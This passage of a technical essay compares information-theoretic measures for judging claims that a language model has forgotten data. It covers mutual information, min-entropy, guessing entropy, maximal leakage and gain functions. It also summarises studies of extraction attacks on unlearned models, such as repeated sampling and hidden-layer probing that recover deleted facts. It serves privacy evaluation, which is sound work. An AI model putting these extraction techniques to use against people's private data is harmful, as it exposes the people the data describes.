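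Xu and Strohmer also prove a guarantee about individual outputs. If the penalty is at most μ nats, an output changes the observer's odds between the two sources by no more than a chosen factor, except with a small probability. For a factor of two, this probability is at most 3√(2μ). With a limit of 0.01 nats, up to 42% of outputs could be exceptions. Guaranteeing at most 1% would require a limit of about 0.0000056 nats.

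### A source label is not a secret

The more serious limitation is that the coin records where an input came from, while the attacker in the twelve-city example wants a person's birth city, so the penalty can be zero even if the model reveals every city.

Suppose the 48 forgotten people are spread evenly over the twelve cities, four to each, and the 60 retained people are too, five to each. Suppose also that unlearning has failed completely, so the model still answers every question correctly. It then names each city one time in twelve, both over the retained people and over the mixture. An observer who sees only the answer learns nothing about the coin, so I(output; Z) is zero. But an attacker who asks about a particular person gets the right city every time, and the mutual information between that person's city and the reply is 3.58 bits, the maximum.

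Xu and Strohmer prove that a model's outputs are close to those of a retrained model if the penalty is low and the model performs well on the retained data. The theorem assumes that the retrained model also performs well and gives similar outputs on the retained data and the mixture. It doesn't rule out the twelve-city failure, because it compares the overall frequencies of outputs, and a retrained model that guessed evenly among the cities would have the same frequencies as a model that answered every question correctly.

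Xu, Ni and colleagues get closer to the content of a text with a bound on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Membership tests often look for text that a model predicts suspiciously well. The bound compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a forgotten text when it reads that text and when it reads retained text. The average difference per token, in nats, is at most:

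2√2 × √I / (γ(1 − α))

Here α is the retained share of the mixture, and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of the forgotten text in either case. If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.01, keeping the difference below 0.1 nats per token requires a mutual information of about one billionth of a nat. Real texts contain tokens much less likely than 1 in 100, which makes the requirement stricter.

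Xu, Ni and colleagues' default version of the penalty weakens the guarantee further. To reduce noise, it also averages the probabilities over all positions in the text. They state that this pooled version gives no general guarantee about whole sequences. It can limit how much a given word's overall probability changes.

### What the experiments found

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Xu, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a Harry Potter novel, then removed the sentences about three characters, one character at a time. The table gives the results after the third removal. The percentages are the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly. In the last column, lower perplexity on Wikipedia text means less general damage.

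| Method | Hermione | Snape | Ron | Retained text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting-MarI | 13.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 60.4% | 38.5 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained text | 10.7% | 15.8% | 16.0% | 78.2% | 61,550 |
| Gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the original model | 9.6% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 49.3% | 34 billion |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 42.0% | 46.0% | 50.4% | 79.9% | 40.3 |

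Forgetting-MarI was the only method that lowered accuracy on all three characters to around 15% without severely damaging the model. In a separate test on the same novel, the penalty and the accuracy on forgotten text fell almost in parallel. The source label therefore seems useful as a training signal for ordinary prose, where forgotten and retained passages use different words. The invented birth cities are a harder case because the answers to both groups of questions look alike.

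Xu, Ni and colleagues also ran a membership test based on the least likely tokens in a text. Its results after Forgetting-MarI were close to those for a model fine-tuned without the forget set. However, GPT-2's original training data probably included the novel, so this reference model may also retain some of the text. None of these tests measures how well an attacker could reconstruct a forgotten sentence.

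Xu and Strohmer tested their method by using it to unlearn 99.5% of an image classifier's training images of the digit 3. The classifier approached the behaviour of a retrained model more steadily than it did with two methods based on gradient ascent. But they minimised a stand-in for the mutual information, calculated from the average probability of each digit. An observer who sees all the probabilities for an image can learn more about its source than this stand-in measures, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the true leakage is low.

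*Decouple to Forget* (2026) uses a variable closer to the secret, which makes its measure more relevant to claims about what an attacker can learn. Its method reduces an upper bound on the mutual information between sensitive attributes and the model's outputs on the forget set. In a test on a privacy version of TOFU, gradient ascent and NPO brought the measure of sensitive information close to zero but also destroyed much of the harmless information. The new method lowered the sensitive measure while keeping more of the harmless information than any other method tested. However, an average over attributes can still hide one person whose data leaks in full.

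### Totals, repeated releases and limits near zero

Mutual information is best suited to measuring total leakage. If the secret is the full list of birth cities for the 48 forgotten people, it contains about 172 bits, treating the cities as independent. If 20 bits leak, the attacker can be certain of at most 5.6 cities on average across the model's possible replies. The total doesn't show whether the attacker always learns the same few cities, gets a slight hint about all 48, or gets the whole list 12% of the time and nothing otherwise. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) instead uses the total mutual information between a trained model and its dataset to measure how much the model must store for a developer to unlearn records later without the retained data.

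Total leakage is also a better basis for a promise than mean leakage. The leakage about one person can never exceed the leakage about everyone together, so a limit on the total limits the average leakage about each person.

Mutual information also adds up neatly over several releases, by the same chain rule that gives the gain from a second version of a model. For two observations, Y₁ and Y₂:

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

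Adding the separate leakages, I(X;Y₁) and I(X;Y₂), can greatly underestimate what the two observations leak together. In Alice's case, each published sum reveals little about her number, but the pair reveals it exactly. When the observations are independent replies from the same model, adding their leakages gives an upper limit, so nine replies from the Lisbon model leak at most 3.39 of the 3.58 bits.

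The other good use is setting limits near zero. A limit on what the model's weights leak also covers every reply and every later analysis of the replies. For the twelve-city claim, a developer could promise that all k replies together leak at most 0.000002 nats about the 48 cities. An attacker with one guess would then name any given person's city correctly no more than 8.4% of the time. A limit that small would normally have to come from a proof, since tests could hardly detect the leak.

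We can infer much less about guessing from a nonzero leakage than from a leakage of zero. A leakage of 0.377 bits about one person's city is compatible with a success rate for guessing it of about 11% to 34%.

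## What min-entropy and guessing entropy show

The range from 11% to 34% is so wide because mutual information doesn't measure guessing. Min-entropy does, since its starting point is the attacker's success rate. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reprints the pages in which Smith proposed it for information flow. Smith's name for the chance that the attacker's single best guess is right is "vulnerability". Before any observation it is:

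V(X) = max p(x)

After seeing observation y, the attacker names the candidate with the highest posterior probability. The average chance of success, weighted by how likely each observation is, is:

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

Conditional min-entropy is minus the logarithm of this average, and leakage is the fall in min-entropy:

H∞(X|Y) = −log₂ V(X|Y)

leakage = H∞(X) − H∞(X|Y) = log₂ (V(X|Y) / V(X))

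One bit of leakage means that the observation has doubled the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, and each further bit doubles it again.

One reply from the Lisbon model raises the chance of guessing the true city on the first try from 1/12 to 34%. Min-entropy falls from 3.58 bits to 1.56, a leakage of 2.03 bits. The refusing model, which names the true city 10.5% of the time, leaks the same amount of mutual information. But it raises the chance of a correct first guess to only 18%, a min-entropy leakage of 1.11 bits.

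The gap between the measures grows with the length of the secret. The model that prints a person's 20-bit code in one reply in 100 raises the attacker's chance of guessing it from about one in a million to one in a hundred. The min-entropy leakage is 13.4 bits, while the mutual information is 0.2 bits. For the same reason, Smith's divisibility program has a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits, compared with 9 for the last-bits program.

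A developer can calculate V(X|Y) without working out any posteriors. For each possible reply, the developer multiplies every candidate's prior by the probability of that reply if the candidate were the true one, and keeps the largest product. V(X|Y) is the sum of these largest products. If the prior is even and the model always gives the same reply for the same secret, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of different replies. A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" therefore leaks at most one bit.

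These figures are for an attacker with unlimited computing power. *Quantifying Information Flow Using Min-Entropy* (Smith, 2011) gives the example of a program that multiplies a secret 100-digit prime by a random 101-digit prime and publishes the result. Only one 100-digit prime divides the published number, so by this measure the secret has leaked completely, although finding it means factoring a number of about 200 digits. High min-entropy leakage therefore doesn't prove that a real attacker could extract the secret, but low leakage protects against attackers with any amount of computing power.

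### Why the average comes before the logarithm

Conditional Shannon entropy is the average of the posteriors' entropies. Defining conditional min-entropy in the same way would produce negative leakage, according to *Quantitative Information Leakage*, a set of lecture slides from École Polytechnique. Alvim and colleagues give an example that works well as a question about membership.

Suppose there is a 2/3 chance that a person's record was in the training data. The model recites the record half the time if it was there and never otherwise. An attacker then sees a recitation one time in three, and when that happens is certain that the record was in the data. Without a recitation, the odds that it was there are even.

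The min-entropy before the observation is −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. Afterwards it is 0 bits a third of the time and 1 bit two thirds of the time, for an average of 0.67 bits. The leakage would be −0.08 bits, as if the attacker were worse off. That can't be right, because the attacker could always ignore the observation.

The logarithm causes the error. Going from a 2/3 chance to certainty lowers min-entropy by 0.58 bits, while going from 2/3 to even odds raises it by 0.42 bits and happens twice as often. In the success rates themselves, one gain of 1/3 offsets two losses of 1/6, so the average is 2/3 both before and after, and the leakage under Smith's definition is zero.

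Alvim and colleagues prove that, for vulnerability measures that average over observations, leakage is never negative if and only if the measure is convex. Convexity means that blending two distributions never gives a vulnerability above the average of their vulnerabilities. The probability that the best guess is correct is convex, but its logarithm is not.

They also consider a more pessimistic version that takes the highest vulnerability any observation produces. This reverses the ranking of the two city models, because one reply from the refusing model can make the attacker certain, while no reply from the Lisbon model gives the attacker more than a 34% chance of guessing correctly. A developer who cannot accept even a rare full disclosure should report the maximum as well as the average.

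### Several guesses

Min-entropy also limits what an attacker can do with more than one guess. After observation y, an attacker with m guesses names the m most likely candidates. None of them is more likely than the top one, so the chance that one of them is right is at most m times the top probability. Averaging over the observations gives:

success with m guesses ≤ m × V(X|Y) = m × 2^(−H∞(X|Y))

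The bound is exact when the m leading candidates are tied after every observation. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (Malacaria, 2011) gives an example with six possible secrets. Four have a probability of 1/16 each and two have 3/8 each, and the observation reveals which group contains the secret. One guess succeeds with probability 1/16 + 3/8 = 7/16, and two guesses succeed exactly twice as often. With three guesses, the true probability is 15/16, but the bound is 21/16, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

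For the Lisbon model, the upper bound on the probability of guessing correctly within two guesses is 68%, and the true probability is 40%. The bound is loose because the second candidate is much less likely than the first.

A developer can also use the bound to set a target. Five guesses will succeed at most 1% of the time if any single guess succeeds at most 0.2% of the time, which requires about 9 bits of remaining min-entropy. This target is impossible for the twelve cities, since five blind guesses are right 42% of the time.

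Smith also draws the reverse conclusion, that if an attacker has a significant chance of success with a practical number of guesses, the chance with one guess must also be significant. This is reasonable for five or fifty guesses, but it fails for an attacker who can try a million candidates. That attacker may be certain to succeed even though any one guess has only a one-in-a-million chance.

### Guessing entropy

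Guessing entropy describes an attacker who never gives up. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, had in mind a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and tries them one at a time until one works. If p₁ is the probability of the most likely candidate, p₂ that of the next, and so on, the expected number of guesses is:

G(X) = Σ i × pᵢ

After an observation, the attacker reorders the candidates by posterior probability, most likely first. The conditional guessing entropy is the expected number of guesses needed to find the secret, averaged over observations. One reply from the Lisbon model lowers the expected number of guesses from 6.5 to 4.96.

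Guessing entropy assumes that the attacker can freely check every guess, as someone with a stolen file of encrypted passwords can. Checking a guess about a person's birth city would normally require another source that contains the answer. The measure also assumes that the attacker keeps guessing until they are right, so the candidate in millionth place adds a million times its probability to the total, even if no real attacker would get that far.

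Massey proved that Shannon entropy sets a floor under the expected number of guesses. If the Shannon entropy H is at least 2 bits, then:

G ≥ ¼ × 2^H + 1

Shannon entropy puts no useful upper limit on guessing entropy, the expected number of guesses. Suppose an attacker gives one six-digit number a probability of 99.8% and spreads the other 0.2% evenly over the remaining 999,999. The Shannon entropy is only 0.06 bits, and the first guess is almost always right. But the expected number of guesses is about 1,000, because the rare failures take half a million guesses on average. That number grows with the number of candidates. Smith describes a secret whose guessing entropy is about 2^997, although the first guess is right half the time.

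### Two posteriors for a six-digit number

Suppose now that the secret is a six-digit number with all million values equally likely. Before any observation, its Shannon entropy and min-entropy are both 19.93 bits, and an attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average. Compare two possible posteriors:

- Posterior A gives one candidate a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999,999. A model that states the right number half the time and a random wrong one otherwise would produce it.
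- Posterior B is even over 2,048 candidates. Hints that rule out every other number would produce it.

| Measure | Posterior A | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 10.97 bits | 11 bits |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 11 bits |
| Guessing entropy | 250,001 guesses | 1,024.5 guesses |

The Shannon entropies are almost equal, so Massey's lower bounds are close too, at 501 guesses for A and 513 for B. The guessing entropies are very different. With A, the attacker needs one guess half the time and an average of 500,001 the other half, so the guessing entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 500,001 = 250,001.

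An attacker's first guess is right half the time with A and one time in 2,048 with B, yet guessing entropy makes A look about 244 times safer. A developer who reported only that guessing entropy had fallen from 500,000 to 250,000 would make a severe leak sound modest.

The chance of success for each number of guesses gives a clearer picture.

| Number of guesses | Success with posterior A | Success with posterior B |
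|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| 2,048 | 50.1% | 100% |
| 500,000 | 75.0% | 100% |

A is the worse leak below 1,026 guesses, as min-entropy indicates, and B is worse above that, as guessing entropy indicates. Min-entropy alone would be misleading if an attacker can test thousands of numbers, because it makes B look ten bits safer even though B is the one that reveals the secret.

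Averaging over replies can distort guessing entropy in the same way. A model that prints the full secret number in half its replies and refuses in the rest also leaves a guessing entropy of about 250,000.

### Attackers who stop early

Password researchers have faced this problem for years, because a few passwords are very common and others are practically unguessable. The hardest passwords mostly determine the expected number of guesses, but a sensible attacker gives up on them and tries another account.

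*On the Incomparability of Entropy and Marginal Guesswork in Brute-Force Attacks* (Pliam, 2000) introduced marginal guesswork, the number of guesses needed to reach a chosen chance of success, and showed that Shannon entropy is not a reliable guide to it. *The Science of Guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) developed a family of such measures and applied them to the passwords of about 70 million Yahoo users. One is the success rate for a fixed number of guesses. Another is the average number of guesses made by an attacker who gives up after enough guesses to reach a chosen success rate, even if none was right.

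| Partial-guessing measure | Posterior A | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within 10 guesses | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| Guesses needed for a 50% chance | 1 | 1,024 |
| Average guesses if the attacker stops there | 1 | 768 |
| Guesses needed for a 60% chance | 200,001 | 1,229 |

Bonneau also converts these measures into bits by finding the uniform distribution that would be equally hard to guess. For a 50% chance of success, A has 1 bit and B has 11. For a 60% chance, A has 18.3 bits and B still has 11, so the figure for A depends heavily on the success rate the attacker will accept. Bonneau estimated that the security of real passwords also varied with the attack, from fewer than 10 bits against someone trying a few guesses on many online accounts to about 20 bits against an ideal offline attack.

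For a claim of forgetting, the success rate within m guesses is the easiest of these measures to use, because a developer can compare it with the baseline for the same number of guesses without converting it first.

### Exposure

An early measure of memorisation in language models also counted guesses. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted invented sentences containing random numbers into a model's training text. They then ranked the possible numbers by how probable the trained model found each one in that sentence. The "exposure" of the inserted number is:

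exposure = log₂ (number of candidates) − log₂ (rank of the true one)

For a six-digit number, exposure is 19.93 bits if the true number ranks first and zero if it ranks last. The rank is the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying candidates in the model's order. If the model has never seen a number, the chance that its exposure is ten bits or more is about 1 in 1,024, so a high value is good evidence of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues used the measure to test Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

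Exposure is less suitable for checking whether a model has forgotten something because it assumes that the attacker guesses in the order of the model's ranking. The imaginary model that never names the true city has zero exposure, but an attacker who starts from the bottom of the ranking finds the city at once.

An average exposure of zero is also the wrong target. If a model never learned the birth cities and the people are spread evenly over the 12 cities, the true city is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 12, which gives an average exposure of 1.18 bits. If the average for the forgotten people is well below that, the developer has probably over-suppressed the answers.

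### When the best guess stays the same

Min-entropy also misses some leaks, which is easiest to see with an uneven prior. Suppose one person in ten has a certain illness, and a developer has removed some medical records from a model. The model now hesitates when asked about a person who is ill, but also when asked about one in six of the people who are well.

The attacker sees hesitation a quarter of the time, and the chance that the person is ill then rises from 10% to 40%. The rest of the time it falls to zero. In both cases the best guess is still "not ill". That guess is right 90% of the time before the observation and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 100% = 90% of the time after it. Min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, whereas mutual information is 0.23 bits.

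The attacker has learned something. An insurer would care whether a customer's risk was 40% or zero, even though "not ill" is the better guess in both cases. Smith shows the same effect with a medical test for a cancer that 0.8% of the people tested have. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. After a positive result, the chance of cancer is 9.4%, almost twelve times higher than before, but the best guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

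Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, describe a general case in which one value of the secret keeps a posterior probability of at least one half after every observation. The best guess about the secret then never changes, and the same holds for the best guess about any other fact that the secret determines.

Min-entropy leakage is especially likely to miss information about membership when few of the candidate records were in the training data. If 5% were, a model's output could raise the probability of membership eightfold for some records, to 40%, and still leak zero bits of min-entropy. A developer who wants to show no leakage at all should use mutual information, which is zero only when the observation is independent of the secret.

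### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues repair the blind spot by considering every secret that the attacker might want to infer from the original one, including secrets that depend on it partly by chance. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation could multiply the chance of guessing any of them. This sounds impossible to calculate, but they prove that it equals:

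maximal leakage = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

The sum is over the possible observations, and the maximum is over all values of the secret that the prior doesn't rule out. In the illness example, people who are ill always hesitate, and people who are well hesitate with probability 1/6. The maximum is therefore 1 for hesitation and 5/6 for an ordinary reply. These add up to 1.83, so maximal leakage is 0.87 bits.

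A real attacker would gain the factor of 1.83 if the secret were slightly different. Suppose the clinic has ten consulting rooms, sends everyone with the illness to room 10, and spreads the other patients evenly over rooms 1 to 9. An attacker trying to guess a patient's room has a 10% chance at first. After hesitation, the best guess is room 10, which is correct 40% of the time. After an ordinary reply, guessing any one of the other nine rooms succeeds one time in nine. The average success rate is 18.3%, or 1.83 times the starting figure.

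It also applies to an attacker who already suspects the illness. With a prior of 50% instead of 10%, the model's reply raises the success rate from 50% to 91.7%. Maximal leakage doesn't depend on the prior probabilities, as long as none is zero. This is very useful to a developer, who rarely knows what an attacker already believes.

Issa and colleagues prove that the same limit holds if the attacker only needs to come close, or chooses what to guess after seeing the reply. It also holds for m guesses, where the attacker's chance of success is at most the baseline for m guesses multiplied by 2 to the power of the maximal leakage.

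A small value of maximal leakage gives a much firmer guarantee than an equally small value of mutual information. If the maximal leakage about a birth city is at most 0.01 nats, an attacker's chance of naming it can rise from 8.3% to at most 8.4%. The same limit on mutual information guarantees only that the chance stays below 15.4%. However, a limit on maximal leakage is harder to meet, because maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information.

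Maximal leakage can overstate the danger when the developer knows what the attacker wants. The attacker who could only bet on "ill" or "not ill" at a prior of 10%, for example, gained nothing. Maximal leakage can also be infinite when the secret is a number with no upper or lower limit. Issa and colleagues show that this happens whenever the secret and the observation follow a joint bell curve and are correlated, however weakly. Because the measure averages over replies, a rare reply can reveal everything even when maximal leakage is low.

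### Counting guesses in the worst case

*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) applies the same idea to guessing entropy. The measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation could reduce the expected number of guesses, again over every secret the attacker might infer from the original one.

They found an exact formula for only one simple case, a yes/no secret with even odds where the observation reveals either the answer or nothing. If p is the chance that the observation reveals nothing, the leakage is log₂ (2/(1 + p)). A model that reveals a record's membership in one reply in ten would leak 0.07 bits, which could reduce the expected number of guesses by at most 5%.

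A version for one particular reply has a general formula. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any candidate's probability fell:

leakage from reply y = max log₂ (p(x) / p(x|y))

When the Lisbon model replies "Lisbon", the probability of every other city falls from 8.3% to 6%, which gives 0.47 bits. Each reply from the model that never names the true city rules out one city, so the leakage by this measure is infinite. Min-entropy leakage for the same reply is only 0.13 bits, because the other eleven cities are still equally likely.

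The value is infinite because the measure considers every related secret. Suppose the attacker wants a person's identity number rather than their birth city, and people born in Oslo have far more possible numbers than everyone else. Ruling out Oslo could then save almost any number of guesses. An infinite value seems too strict for a claim about birth cities, but it correctly indicates that the model lets the attacker rule out a birth city with certainty.

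### Scoring partial answers

An attacker may also profit from an answer that is only partly right. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a way to score such answers. A gain function g(w, x) states how much the attacker gains from taking action w when the secret is x. The attacker chooses the action with the highest expected gain:

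V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

After an observation, the attacker chooses again using the posterior, and their expected gain is averaged over observations. If the action is to name one candidate and the gain is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this average is Smith's vulnerability. If the action is to name m candidates, it is the success rate with m guesses.

Min-entropy leakage gives no credit for partly correct guesses. For example, suppose two models retain a six-digit number. One always reveals the first three digits and nothing else, while the other prints the whole number once in 1,000 replies and otherwise refuses. Both raise the chance of guessing the full number from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so their min-entropy leakage is almost the same. If the gain is instead the share of digits the attacker gets right, blind guessing scores 10%, and the score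 rises to 55% with the first model but only 10.1% with the second. For a forgotten text, a developer could score the share of words an attacker recovers.

Gain functions can penalise mistakes too. Suppose an attacker gains 1 point for naming the right city, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and may also stay silent. Against the Lisbon model, the attacker should stay silent, because a guess has an expected score of 0.34 − 0.66, or −0.32. Against the refusing model, the attacker can average 0.105 points per reply by guessing only when the model names a city, which makes the answer certain. The Lisbon model is the worse leak by min-entropy, but the refusing model is worse under this scoring.

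The framework also includes the older entropies if the attacker tries to minimise a loss. For guessing entropy, the attacker chooses an order for the candidates, and the loss is the position of the true one. For Shannon entropy, the attacker states probabilities, and the loss is a logarithmic penalty. Alvim and colleagues (2019) prove that every continuous and convex measure of vulnerability comes from some gain function. Choosing such a measure therefore means deciding what the attacker gains from each guess, and a developer who reports "bits leaked" has made that decision, even if only implicitly.

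Maximal leakage covers all gain functions whose scores are never negative, so a developer who can't choose one can use it instead. It doesn't cover the penalty example, where the attacker's expected score rises from zero. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) combines the two approaches in a family of measures that includes maximal leakage.

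### When the measures have to agree

The measures sometimes agree. Malacaria compared systems that always give the same output for the same secret. If one system's outputs distinguish every pair of secrets that another's do, it leaks at least as much for every prior, whether leakage is measured by Shannon entropy, the chance of success in any given number of guesses, or the expected number of guesses.

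Conversely, if neither system makes all the distinctions of the other, which one leaks more depends on the prior. Suppose a person was born in one of four cities. One model reveals only whether the city is in the pair Paris and Cairo or the pair Lisbon and Oslo. Another reveals only whether it is in the pair Paris and Lisbon or the pair Cairo and Oslo. If all four cities are equally likely, the models leak the same amount. But if the attacker already knows that the answer is Paris or Lisbon, the first model reveals which and the second adds nothing. If the attacker has narrowed it down to Paris or Cairo, the reverse is true.

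Alvim and colleagues describe a similar result for probabilistic systems such as language models. One system never leaks more than another, for any prior and any gain function, exactly when its outputs could be produced by processing the other's outputs without using the secret. Text sampled from a model therefore never leaks more than the model's probabilities. With two different unlearning methods, usually neither one's outputs can be produced from the other's in this way, so which method leaks less depends on the attacker's prior and on what counts as a success.

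## Choosing a measure that matches the attacker's budget

What counts as a success depends largely on how many tries the attacker has and whether they can tell when a try has worked. A thief with a stolen bank card may get three attempts at the PIN before the machine keeps the card. Someone trying to recover a paragraph that a chatbot was meant to forget can ask a thousand times, but then has to pick the real paragraph out of a thousand plausible ones.

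A claim of forgetting must therefore specify both budgets, as in the twelve-city form. The guess budget, m, is the number of candidate answers the attacker can try, and the sample budget, k, is the number of replies the attacker can draw from the model.

| What limits the attacker | Fitting measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | Success rate of the best guess, or min-entropy leakage | This is exactly what the attacker wants to maximise |
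| A list of m guesses | Chance that the secret is among the m likeliest candidates | Min-entropy gives only an upper limit here, which is often far too high |
| k samples, with a way to recognise the right answer | Chance that at least one sample contains the secret, worked out for each secret separately | The attacker takes whatever the model emits, so how often it emits the secret matters more than how the secret ranks |
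| Unlimited checked guesses | Number of guesses needed for a chosen chance of success, with guessing entropy beside it | The attacker always succeeds in the end, so only the effort varies |
| Unknown | Maximal leakage | It limits the attacker's gain for any prior and any number of guesses |

Guessing entropy shouldn't be the only measure in the fourth row because a few very long searches can dominate it, as they did with the six-digit number. Mutual information fits none of these attackers, though it's still the best choice for totals and for limits close to zero.

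In the twelve-city example, the attacker should have one guess and many samples. An attacker who could check guesses freely would find any birth city within twelve tries without needing the model.

### Guessing in order and sampling

With m guesses, the attacker's chance of success is the sum of the m highest posterior probabilities. An attacker who draws samples and checks each one succeeds if the secret turns up at least once. If each sample contains it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is:

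success with k samples = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of tries an attacker needs can differ greatly depending on whether they read the model's probabilities or sample its answers. For example, a model might give 60% to one wrong answer, 30% to another and 1% to the true one, with the remaining 9% spread over rarer answers. An attacker who reads the probabilities and tests answers from most to least likely is right on the third guess. An attacker who samples mostly gets the two wrong answers and needs 69 replies for an even chance of seeing the true one.

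The gap is wider for long texts. If a model assigns 90% probability to each correct token of a 50-token passage, a random sample reproduces the passage 0.5% of the time, and the attacker needs 135 samples for a 50% chance of producing it. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces the whole passage on the first attempt.

Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that sampling would find. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens, then diverged because the next correct token was only the model's second choice. Random sampling reproduced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time. Many tests use only greedy decoding and would have recorded no leak.

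It also matters whether the attacker can recognise the correct answer. The table again uses the Lisbon model, which names the true city 34% of the time and each other city 6% of the time.

| Replies drawn | One guess, no way to check | Can check every city the model names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 40% | 71% |

A second reply doesn't help an attacker who can't check whether a reply is correct. If it matches the first, the attacker keeps the same guess, and if it differs, the two cities are equally likely. Many more replies would still reveal the true city, because it is the one that appears most often. A secret that appears once in a thousand replies is safer from an attacker who can't recognise it, unless its rarity identifies it.

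### Twenty candidates for a deleted fact

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) was an early paper that allowed the attacker a list of guesses. The attack succeeds if the true answer is anywhere among B candidates, so B plays the role of m. The paper considers three situations. The attacker may be able to test candidates, as with passwords. The attacker may be able to act on all of them at once, such as by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. Or the "attacker" may be the person the data is about, who knows the answer and would not accept that a model had deleted their address if the address reliably appeared among ten candidates.

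They took 587 facts that the language model GPT-J knew and used ROME, a method that edits one layer of a model, to replace the answers one at a time with a meaningless reply. Their strongest attack picked out words whose probability rose or fell sharply from one layer to the next. Its first candidate was right 18% of the time, and its list of 20 candidates contained the answer 38% of the time. With a related editing method and a different set of questions, a list of 20 contained the answer up to 89% of the time.

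Min-entropy would have been little help here. A success rate of 18% with one guess implies an upper limit of 360% with 20 guesses, and a limit above 100% rules nothing out. The measured success rate rose by only 20 percentage points with the 19 additional guesses, and longer lists added hardly anything.

Patil and colleagues also attacked the edited model from outside, by rewording the question and sampling replies. This worked 29% of the time with a budget of 20. They call the budget B in both attacks, but here it is a sample budget, because a reply that repeats an earlier answer still counts toward it.

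Each figure measures leakage only after we subtract the baseline, which is how often an attacker would succeed without the model's hidden layers. The facts were public, so when the answer to a question is a country, a list of the 20 most likely countries will often contain it anyway.

### Sampling an unlearned model 128 times

*Leak@k*, released in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, evaluates unlearning under a budget of k sampled replies. It measures the expected score of the most revealing reply. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance that at least one of the k leaks.

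The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k replies and look. *Leak@k* uses a less noisy method, which draws n replies, with n larger than k, and counts the number that leak, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one leak:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The experiments used 200 replies per question. If one of the 200 leaks, the estimate is 0.5% for k = 1 and 64% for k = 128. The method is right on average, but one reply can change the estimate for a single question a lot, and zero leaks in 200 would give an estimate of zero, so the estimates need error bars.

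The table gives results for a small Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. A second language model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, LoUK is another unlearning method, and RULE is the method that *Leak@k* proposes.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
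| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The choice of k can change which method looks better. With one sample, LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 samples it leaks more. A developer who reported only the one-sample results would recommend the wrong method for defending against an attacker who can draw 128.

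A developer also cannot calculate the last column from the first. If the retrained model had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, 128 samples would almost certainly reveal every answer. The actual figure is 62.2% because the questions differ, and some answers appear in nearly every reply while others hardly ever do. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds for one secret at a time, so the developer has to apply it to each question before averaging the results.

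Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many services let users set "top-p", which restricts the model at each step to its most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature (which makes sampling more random), but rose clearly when top-p was 1.0, even at a low temperature. A sample budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the claim also states these settings and whether users can change them.

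RULE does so well because it trains against this kind of attack. It draws several replies to each forget-set question, adds the leaking replies to the forget set, trains the model again and repeats. The model also did slightly better than the retrained one on retained questions, so general damage doesn't explain the low figures. The gains were much smaller on MUSE's news articles, where the score is word overlap with the true answer. The highest-scoring of 16 replies averaged 0.50 after RULE and 0.54 after BLUR-NPO.

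### Why the retrained model "leaks"

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet a set of 128 samples from it contains the right answer 62.2% of the time. Those right answers must be guesses, because the model has no forget-set data to leak, but the test counts them as leaks.

Even a model that has no information about a person and picks one of the twelve cities at random will name the correct one within 128 replies more than 99.99% of the time. Its replies reveal nothing about which city is correct, because it names each of the other eleven just as often. An attacker who could recognise the correct city could have found it by going through the list without the model.

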